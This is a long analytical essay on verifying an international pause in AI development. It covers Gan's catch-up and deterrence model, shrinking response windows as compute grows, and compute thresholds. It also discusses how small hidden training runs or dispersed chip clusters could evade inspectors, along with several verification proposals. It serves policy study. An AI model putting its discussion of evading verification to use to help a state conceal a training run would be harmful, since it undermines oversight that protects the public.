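Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2 and a u of about 3.9. Copying then accounts for u ÷ (1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

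Suppose the follower is six months, or 100 points, behind the leader. To keep pace, it must gain 16.7 points a month, of which 13.3 come from copying and 3.4 from its own research. When the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy each month. After six months it has closed 69 points of the gap and slowed to 7.5 points a month. It needs another six months to close the last 31 points, and by the end it is gaining only the 3.4 points a month from its own research. A follower that made all 16.7 points through its own research would not slow down, and would catch up in six months.

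The 80% is calculated from the two estimates. With a lead of four months instead of six, the same formula gives 94%, and with eight months it gives 58%. The six-month lead is within the range of measured lags for 2026, but the one-year catch-up time is a judgement about something that has never happened.

The equation also fits the "perpetual catch-up" of open-weight models. If the leader keeps moving at ν points a month, the gap settles at (ν − a) ÷ δ. In the example, a leader moving at 16.7 points a month stays 100 points ahead indefinitely. The follower copies fast enough to keep the gap from growing but can't overtake, because the closer it gets, the less there is to copy. The leader could slow to 3.4 points a month and stay in front, but with a smaller lead it would have less time to react to a surprise.

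### Two followers with the same lag

In Gan's full model, research accelerates because better AI makes it more productive and the supply of compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles once a year. With these additions, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Gan then varies the source of that progress. Every follower in this table starts six months behind:

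| Share of progress from copying | Speed of own research, compared with the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The first four followers also start at the same speed but lose different amounts of it as the gap closes. The last follower needs less than six months because it repeats the leader's most recent six months of work with the larger stock of chips available now.

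A short lag is therefore ambiguous evidence about how long a leader could safely pause. Two rivals could have the same score on every benchmark even though one would take almost three times as long as the other to catch up. To tell them apart, the leader would have to know how much of each rival's progress depended on the leader's own progress.

Less copying seems to help the follower in this table because a follower that copies less does more research of its own, enough to keep the same initial speed. When Gan halves diffusion alone, catch-up time lengthens by 2.9 months, from 12.0 to 14.9, because nothing replaces what the follower can no longer copy.

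In the 100-point example, halving δ raises T\* from 12 months to about 16 if own research stays at 3.4 points a month. If own research rises to 10 points a month as δ halves, so that the follower still gains 16.7, T\* falls to less than 8.

So a leader gains time by preventing theft and distillation, as long as the follower does not make up the lost speed. If tighter security led the follower to build a research programme strong enough to restore its old speed, the leader would have less time than before. Restricting the follower's chips slows the follower's own research, and in Gan's model a slowdown of a quarter gives the leader another 1.5 months. He does not estimate the cost or feasibility of any of these measures.

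The twelve-month figure may also overstate the leader's advantage. In Gan's main case, the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says that before the agreement in the Plan A scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute and China has 8%. By Gan's rule, a tenth of the compute should support research at about 0.32 times the leader's speed (the square root of 0.1). That falls between the second and third rows of the table and gives a catch-up time of eight or nine months. Chinese developers might use their chips less productively than American developers do, but V3 and R1 give little reason to think they are several times less productive.

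### What deters a government from cheating

In the second half of the paper, both countries have agreed to pause. They stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research. Each then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. Gan assigns a value to each outcome from one country's point of view:

| This country | Its rival | Value | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | C = 2.5 | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d |
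| Advances | Pauses and never responds | T = 3.2 | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c |
| Advances | Advances | R = 1.0 | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c |
| Pauses and never responds | Advances | S = 0.6 | (1 − p₁)Y − d |

T here is a payoff and has nothing to do with the catch-up time T\*. The other symbols are:

- **Y** is the value of surviving, which Gan sets at 1.
- **Z** is the extra value of having full strategic control, set at 4.
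- **χ** is the share of that control a country can expect if neither side prevails, set at one half.
- **p₀, p₁ and p₂** are the chances of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, when neither, one or both countries advance. They are 10%, 20% and 40%.
- **c and d** are the costs of developing AI and of pausing, set at 0.8 and 0.2.

For mutual restraint, for example, the formula gives 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5.

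Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring changes the calculation by making cheating a gamble. Let w be the response window in months, and let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find evidence of a secret advance. If the findings come at random, the chance of at least one within the window is

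1 − e^(−mw)

After a timely finding, the other country resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If no finding comes in time, the cheat gets 3.2. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make this gamble no better than complying:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

The chance can be so low because successful cheating would raise the cheat's payoff by only 0.7 compared with complying, while getting caught would lower it by 1.5.

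The general condition for deterrence is

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example, it equals ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a twelve-month window, inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

Both countries also have to be willing to pay for this. Each pays η × m, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, and will join only if what remains is worth at least as much as racing. The condition for participation is therefore

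m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Gan sets η at 27, so the most monitoring that either country would accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can work if monitoring is between 0.032 and 0.056 findings a month, but it still might not, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will do better by cheating too.

### The breakouts that deterrence does not stop

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would miss 68% of breakouts until it was too late. This does not matter in the model, because governments know all the payoffs and act on them, so the threat of detection deters every attempt. A real government might still attempt a breakout if it valued victory more than its rival supposed or believed it had found a way around the inspectors, and it would probably succeed.

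More monitoring would reduce this risk, but only slightly at a price both countries would pay. With 0.056 findings a month and a twelve-month window, a breakout still has a 51% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. That much monitoring would cost each country 5.2 at Gan's prices, more than twice the value of the pause.

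So monitoring can be good enough to deter a rational cheat and still give poor protection against one who goes ahead anyway. A government that expected a successful breakout to mean permanent defeat would be very unlikely to accept a roughly two-in-three chance that the cheat would succeed.

The inspectors in Gan's model also never raise a false alarm. Rusk and McNamara had to worry about earthquakes that looked like bombs, and data centre inspectors would have to worry about ordinary computing that looked like training. A false finding could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Gan says allowing for such errors could make cooperation harder.

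### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both countries keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but more compute to close it with. In the 100-point example, doubling the follower's own research from 3.4 to 6.8 points a month cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

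Gan takes the follower's catch-up time, less any time the leader needs to restart, as the leader's chance to respond. In the main example restarting takes no time at all. The full model gives these results:

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
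| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the pause is barely worth keeping at month 18 and not worth keeping at month 24. The turning point comes when the monitoring needed to deter cheating equals the most that the countries will pay for. This happens at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to ξ ÷ 0.056, or 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but neither government would pay for the monitoring required.

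This is the "clock" in the paper's title. Neither country has broken the agreement, and the gap between their best models is the same as on the first day. A fixed deadline for inspectors also becomes inadequate. Inspectors who need ten months to uncover a secret programme would have two months to spare at the start of the pause, but a year later they would be more than a month too late.

The date is sensitive to nearly everything Gan assumes:

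| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower gets 61% of its progress from copying | 8.0 |
| Follower gets 41% of its progress from copying | 2.5 |
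| Follower has equal compute and copies nothing | Never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. The same saving would let an agreement begin with a follower that has equal compute. Matching safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause more valuable and a breakout less tempting. The speed of AI progress matters surprisingly little. If AI at full speed took 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing all human scientists, the date would move only to month 19.1.

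### Applying the clock to Plan A

Month 18.9 is well short of Plan A's five-year pause, but Gan's example differs from the plan in ways that pull in both directions.

Forethought reports that compute in the Plan A scenario grows by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year between 2034 and 2040, compared with 4 in Gan's example. Research capacity roughly triples over the 18.9 months in Gan's example. At the middle of Plan A's range, and with Gan's rule for turning compute into research, the same tripling would take almost five years, about as long as the planned pause. The AI Futures Project thinks extra compute has a larger effect than Gan assumes, with each tenfold increase making research about five times faster. On that estimate, the tripling would take about three and a half years.

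The pause in Gan's example also comes at a lower level of ability, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Under Plan A, the pause comes when AI can do the work of top experts in every field, and by Gan's assumptions such AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. A secret project would then have far better researchers, so the window could be shorter than twelve months from the start.

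The secret projects also differ in size. Gan's follower cheats with its whole normal research programme, while Plan A is designed to leave a cheat with only about 1.5% of its chips. By the square-root rule, that would slow the cheat's own research by a factor of eight. Yet T\* rises only to about 26 months in the simple formula, because copying continues at the same rate however few chips the follower has. A real project would need compute to train a model on whatever it copied, so the formula must underestimate the delay. This makes it unsuitable for judging small hidden clusters, but Kokotajlo's argument about them does not depend on it. He told 80,000 Hours that if a tiny project could reach superintelligence in two years, the large open projects could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the tiny project should worry even more about having no agreement.

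Forethought argues differently from Gan but reaches a more alarming version of the same conclusion about growing compute. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who average one finding every 31 months would be too slow to catch it in time. Plan A relies on its live public research records for faster detection, but Forethought doubts these would be reliable against a state with millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in them.

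To deal with the growing stock of chips, Plan A relies on the threat of destroying them. If both sides carried out the threat, a cheat would lose most of the extra compute that had shortened the window. Forethought mainly questions whether the wronged country would follow through. Destroying the cheat's data centres would invite retaliation against its own, at enormous economic cost, and the cheat could already have copied its new model elsewhere. Kokotajlo replied that the cost has to be high so that governments use the threat only against something they fear even more. He accepted that they might hesitate if the danger seemed modest.

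Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. In Gan's terms, that would stop the clock, unless the follower's own research sped up for other reasons. But better algorithms are easier to leak to a hidden project than chips are, and, as Kokotajlo pointed out, nobody can uninvent them if the agreement fails.

### What the payoffs and windows assume

Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. He also chose the cost of monitoring and the risks in the game. The 32%, the 6.9 months and month 18.9 all depend on these numbers, but the existence of a clock does not, because growing compute shortens catch-up time whatever governments want.

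One assumption is that each country would get half the control in an open race. A leader with a head start would probably get more. If it got 55%, the follower would have less to gain from a pause, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. At 60%, cooperation would end at month 2.9.

The risk of catastrophe matters even more. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, twice the risk he uses in the game. At that risk, a leader that discovered a secret advance would rather let its rival win than join the race. The rival would know this, so detection would not deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. But by month 10.4 the window is again too short, so the agreement could work for about four months. If the scenario's risk is much lower,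 at 25% for a single country developing AI at full speed, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

The equations determine the response window only for cheating by the follower. For cheating by the leader, Gan assumes that the follower has twelve months to respond at every point in the pause. The leader's secret programme would also benefit from extra chips, so there is no obvious reason for this window to stay constant. Gan tests a version in which the leader wins once it has made as much progress as twelve months of full-speed development would bring at the start of the pause. The window for the leader's cheating then shrinks faster than the window for the follower's, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. If the leader must instead reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, cooperation still ends at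 month 18.9.

Gan's most important assumption is that a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the leader's frozen model. But in his model, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for the full 36 months, the follower would pass the leader after a year, and the leader would still be the first to surpass human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, after restarting on schedule. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to copy, and its own research would run at only 13% of the leader's speed.

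Gan therefore concedes that a breakout by this follower would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered. His result applies where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because its holder can use it before either side reaches the final stage. The follower in this example would be ahead for at least two years, ample time to attack a rival's networks or data centres if its AI were good enough, but the model does not cover whether it would be. A follower with stronger research of its own would be harder to overtake again, so the concession is most likely to hold for one that depends mostly on copying.

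If only finishing first matters, the leader's secret programme is the one to fear in Gan's example, and its window is the one Gan had to assume.

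## When easy catch-up makes undetected cheating tolerable, and when it does not

Gan's response window depends on how fast a follower could catch up with a leader that has stopped, which has never happened. The nearest evidence comes from followers that caught up without an agreement:

| Leader's achievement | What others matched | How soon | Main route | What the follower could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
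| OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek-R1 equalled its mathematics and programming, but not its factual knowledge | About four months after o1-preview | Own research on a strong base model, perhaps with some copying | Announcement, scores and paid access |
| Closed frontier models of 2026 | Open-weight models reached their general test scores | Mostly four to nine months | Own research, published methods and distillation | Announcements, scores and paid access |
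| Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 could do the same kinds of hacking tasks, less reliably | About four months | Further training of an existing model | Announcement and scores, but no access |
| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI each found some | Unknown | Independent research | Nothing |
| American atomic bomb | The Soviet Union tested a similar bomb | Four years | Espionage and a large industrial effort | The bomb's use in war, and stolen designs |

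In every row with a known interval, the follower knew what it was trying to match, and the leader did not use its lead to stop the follower by force.

Some people conclude from such cases that states can tolerate some undetected cheating, because the cheater's lead will soon disappear. Others conclude that states should fear cheating more, because so many actors are close enough to try it.

### The argument for tolerance

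The argument for tolerance has four premises:

1. A hidden training run puts the cheat ahead of the states that complied.
2. Those states could reach the same capability within months of learning about it.
3. Before they do, the cheat cannot use its lead to gain anything lasting.
4. The other states will discover the run eventually, and will still have the chips, staff and political will to respond.

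If all four hold, a missed run leaves the other states behind for some months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly write that losing an AI race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage, because the losers might catch up in time.

The table supports the second premise best, though only for leads that followers knew about. The third premise is more doubtful, since stolen messages and hidden access to a rival's networks could outlast the lead.

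Whether the fourth premise holds depends partly on the agreement. Under the bargain Daley considers, both sides keep developing AI and only declare their large runs, so a wronged state would have working laboratories and could respond at once. MIRI's researchers want to halt research as well as large runs, possibly for decades. After ten years of that, a wronged state would have to rebuild its laboratories before it could start to catch up. A strict agreement therefore makes its members less able to recover from a violation and gives them more reason to insist on early detection.

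### The argument for alarm

The opposite argument also starts from easy catch-up:

1. A state just behind the frontier needs only a short secret effort to pass an agreed limit.
2. As catching up gets easier, more states and companies can attempt it.
3. The training run they need gets smaller every year, so inspectors are less likely to notice it.
4. Whoever passes the limit first could do lasting harm before others respond.

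R1 illustrates the first premise. DeepSeek needed only 512 chips for less than 12 days to turn V3 into a reasoning model. A cheat could skip the more expensive stage, training the base model, by downloading an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the frontier. But later advances may need much more computing, as Amodei argued.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft agreement by MIRI's researchers, gives two rough estimates relevant to the second premise. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

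The more states are capable of cheating, the more likely it is that at least one will, even if each is unlikely to. Suppose each state has a 2% chance of starting a secret project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one starts that year is about 4% with two such states and 18% with ten.

The fourth premise contradicts the third premise of the argument for tolerance. Both sides can agree that catching up is easy and still disagree about what a state could do with a short lead.

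### How quickly the necessary run shrinks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers first compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, which showed how much ability rises with compute alone. They attributed the remaining improvement in frontier models to better methods and data. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take

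10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years

The next table applies this to a cheat with 3,000 hidden chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It assumes spies or inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing the run each month.

| Start of the run | Operations needed | Length of the run | Chance of discovery before it ends |
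|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32 months | 80% |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 months | 24% |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 27 days | 4% |

The 5% is invented, but any constant monthly chance would produce the same pattern. The cheat would also finish sooner by leaving the chips idle for a year first, in about 17 months rather than the 32 it needs if it starts today.

Inspectors can find hidden chips whether or not they are running. If the same 5% monthly chance of detection applied to the chips, a cheat that hid them for two years would have a 71% chance of being discovered. As training runs shrink, inspectors therefore have a strong reason to look for chips as well as for signs of training.

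They also make some existing inspection plans less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices that monitor the chips from outside, and three on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The system is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. In two years, the run in the table would be too short to count as such a project.

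### What happens to a compute threshold

A rule that made states declare every training run above 10^25 operations would cover today's 10^26-operation run. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, a state could reach the same capability after about 15 months without declaring anything. To prevent this, the parties would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its level every year. They would then have more sites to inspect and more ordinary commercial work to distinguish from cheating.

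Undetected cheating is a bigger problem for a pause than for an agreement that lets development continue. While the frontier is advancing, a cheater who cheaply repeats last year's best training run gets a model that is a year behind. During a pause, the same model would still be as good as any that others are allowed to build, and a slightly larger secret run would produce a better one.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. It is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, with central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. If the rate were 1, a threshold would never need to change. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for large and small runs, which the researchers did not have enough data to test.

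MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how cheaply later developers match a capability that someone else has already reached, which is closer to a cheat's problem. Its author expects about a twentyfold fall over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. This may be too high, because some newer models do well on the tests only because their developers prepared them for those tests. The draft agreement uses an older estimate of threefold a year. It would ban all training above 10^24 operations, and the choice of rate decides how long that limit would keep out a capability that takes 10^26 today:

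| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until the run fits under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| Twentyfold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |

These rates come from years of open competition, and an agreement might slow them, but limiting compute alone would not stop them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop the methods used in two prominent open models. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10^20 operations, and around two-thirds of the methods took fewer than 10^22. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the gain may come from better training data, which a hidden project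 could copy.

Counting operations can also miss part of what makes a model capable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the European Union drafted its AI law. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which the rules often leave out.

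One alternative is to limit ability directly. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on levels of pretraining loss and pass each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would not become outdated as training grew cheaper. But pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and inspectors cannot measure the loss of a model they have not found.

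### Two scenarios with a four-month catch-up time

Suppose that country A secretly trains a model beyond the agreed limit, and that country B can match it four months after learning of it. How late B can afford to learn of it depends on how long A needs to turn its lead into something B cannot undo:

latest useful discovery = time A needs to use its lead − time B needs to respond

In the first scenario, A's model is excellent at designing weapons, but A needs a year to build and deploy them. B can discover the project as late as eight months after A finishes training (12 − 4 = 8) and still have an equally good model by the time the weapons are ready. B would also need time to build its own weapons or defences, so the real deadline would be somewhat earlier. Even so, inspections every few months might be enough, and missing a small run would rarely matter.

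In the second scenario, A's model is excellent at hacking, and A needs three weeks to disable B's military communications. B would have to discover the project more than three months before A finishes training. If the training run lasts only 27 days, A will not have started it by that deadline, so inspectors could find only the chips.

Both scenarios have the same catch-up time, but they differ in how early inspections must catch cheating to meet Nitze's standard of detection in time for an effective response. Slow inspections would be enough in the first, while the second would require extremely early ones. In Gan's model, a pause between equally capable countries can work only if a cheat's lead must reach about seven months to be decisive.

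B could also protect itself without catching up. If it could disconnect its important systems within a week, it could discover the hacking project two weeks after training ended and still be in time. B's safety in the second scenario depends much more on preparing such defences than on how quickly its laboratories can copy A's work.

Real capabilities probably fall into both groups, because new weapons need factories and software does not. The second scenario is speculative, since nobody has shown that an AI model could disable a well-defended military in weeks. If AI greatly sped up its owner's research, A's lead could also grow while B tried to catch up, and the four-month estimate would be wrong.

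### Daley: warning each other about large runs

The exchange of warnings that Daley considers requires both countries to believe that small leads do not last. They must also expect to keep developing AI, and they must lose more by responding to surprises in an emergency than they gain from secrecy. These conditions resemble the first scenario. The bargain sets no limits, so a country that cheats gains only surprise.

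Even so, Daley wants evidence while a run is still in progress. He suggests continuous records from the chips, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection or a partial loss of market access.

He also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The agreement's opponents in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Easy catch-up probably makes this worse, because a rival close behind can quickly use any secrets its inspectors learn.

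### MIRI's researchers: finding the chips

MIRI's researchers want to prevent the first superintelligence rather than rely on catching up to it. They fear it would kill everyone, in which case a second one four months later would not help.

Their draft bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. R1, which used about 4 × 10^24, would have been illegal. The draft also prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24.

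Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would focus more on tracking chips than data centres, partly because a cheat could spread one training run across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a slow external link. The external link would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for sharing a large training run with other groups.

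Efficiency gains threaten this plan too. If they continued at sixfold a year, in about three and a half years 16 chips could do in one year what takes 10^26 operations today. MIRI accepts that states would eventually have to change which chips they monitor, and the draft warns that even consumer computers could become dangerous. A single discovery can also cause a sudden jump in efficiency. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

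For these reasons the draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a small secret team leaves much less evidence than a large data centre, so the research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

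The parties also accept a risk by letting existing chips keep running, because a country that abandoned the agreement could quickly use them for training. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use.

### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: seeing a project early enough to sabotage it

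Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps, and they want the threat of it to deter any bid for dominance. A state would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or model. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat alone might lead countries to avoid provocative projects.

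Sabotage could be much faster than catching up, so it suits the second scenario better. But it has to happen before the project is finished and its owner can copy the model elsewhere. The saboteur also has to know which project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections partly so that states do not mistake ordinary AI services for a bid for dominance.

They are confident that states can find their targets. They write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that hiding a huge data centre underground would make construction take three to five times as long. Both points are much stronger for today's large commercial projects than for a small government one. If a state could do the necessary training on 3,000 chips in 27 days, its rivals would see little and have little time to act.

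The three authors foresee part of this problem. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous model, which would help if AI development came to need fewer chips. This might persuade a state to open more of its declared sites, but somebody would still have to find the undeclared ones.

### Why leader and follower read the evidence differently

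Suppose the United States leads China by six months and both countries agree to pause. American officials worry mainly about a secret Chinese run. If catching up is easy, China can quickly close the gap and pass the American models, so the evidence from R1 and GLM-5.3 is alarming to them. Chinese officials worry mainly about a secret American run, which would start with a lead. The same evidence is reassuring to them because it suggests that China could catch up. If catching up were hard, the Americans would have less to fear than the Chinese.

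Both reactions may be exaggerated. China is reassured by evidence from leads that were public, and Americans are alarmed because they assume China could do something important with a brief lead.

The leading government may also know that its unreleased models are speeding up its research, while the follower has to guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. A government could give the same reason for keeping such evidence from its rivals, who might then assume the worst.

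Easy catch-up makes a follower's cheating more dangerous, but it also makes the leader's advantage less valuable. A leader that expects to lose its advantage within a year therefore has more reason to accept monitoring, but also to demand that it be strict.

If both countries believed that a short lead could do little lasting harm, they could settle for declarations of large training runs and regular counts of chips. Each would also need to keep its own laboratories ready to resume work, since it could tolerate undetected cheating only if it were able to catch up.

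A leader that feared a sprint by the follower would want inspectors to search for hidden chips and small clusters. It would also have to protect its own models from theft and distillation.

A follower that feared the leader was advancing in secret would need to know what the leader's unreleased models could do and how much computing power the leader used for research. Scher and Thiergart describe tests that run in a protected part of a chip, using only code that both sides have approved, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They caution that today's chips may not withstand tampering by a state and that the tests are still crude.

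Public test scores would be a poor substitute. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* took two to three months to detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and it gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. Two to three months might be fast enough in the first scenario, but in the second the attack would already be over. The method also works only for models that outsiders can test. The follower would therefore need access to the leader's laboratories, and the easier it is to copy what inspectors see there, the less willing the leader will be to let them in.
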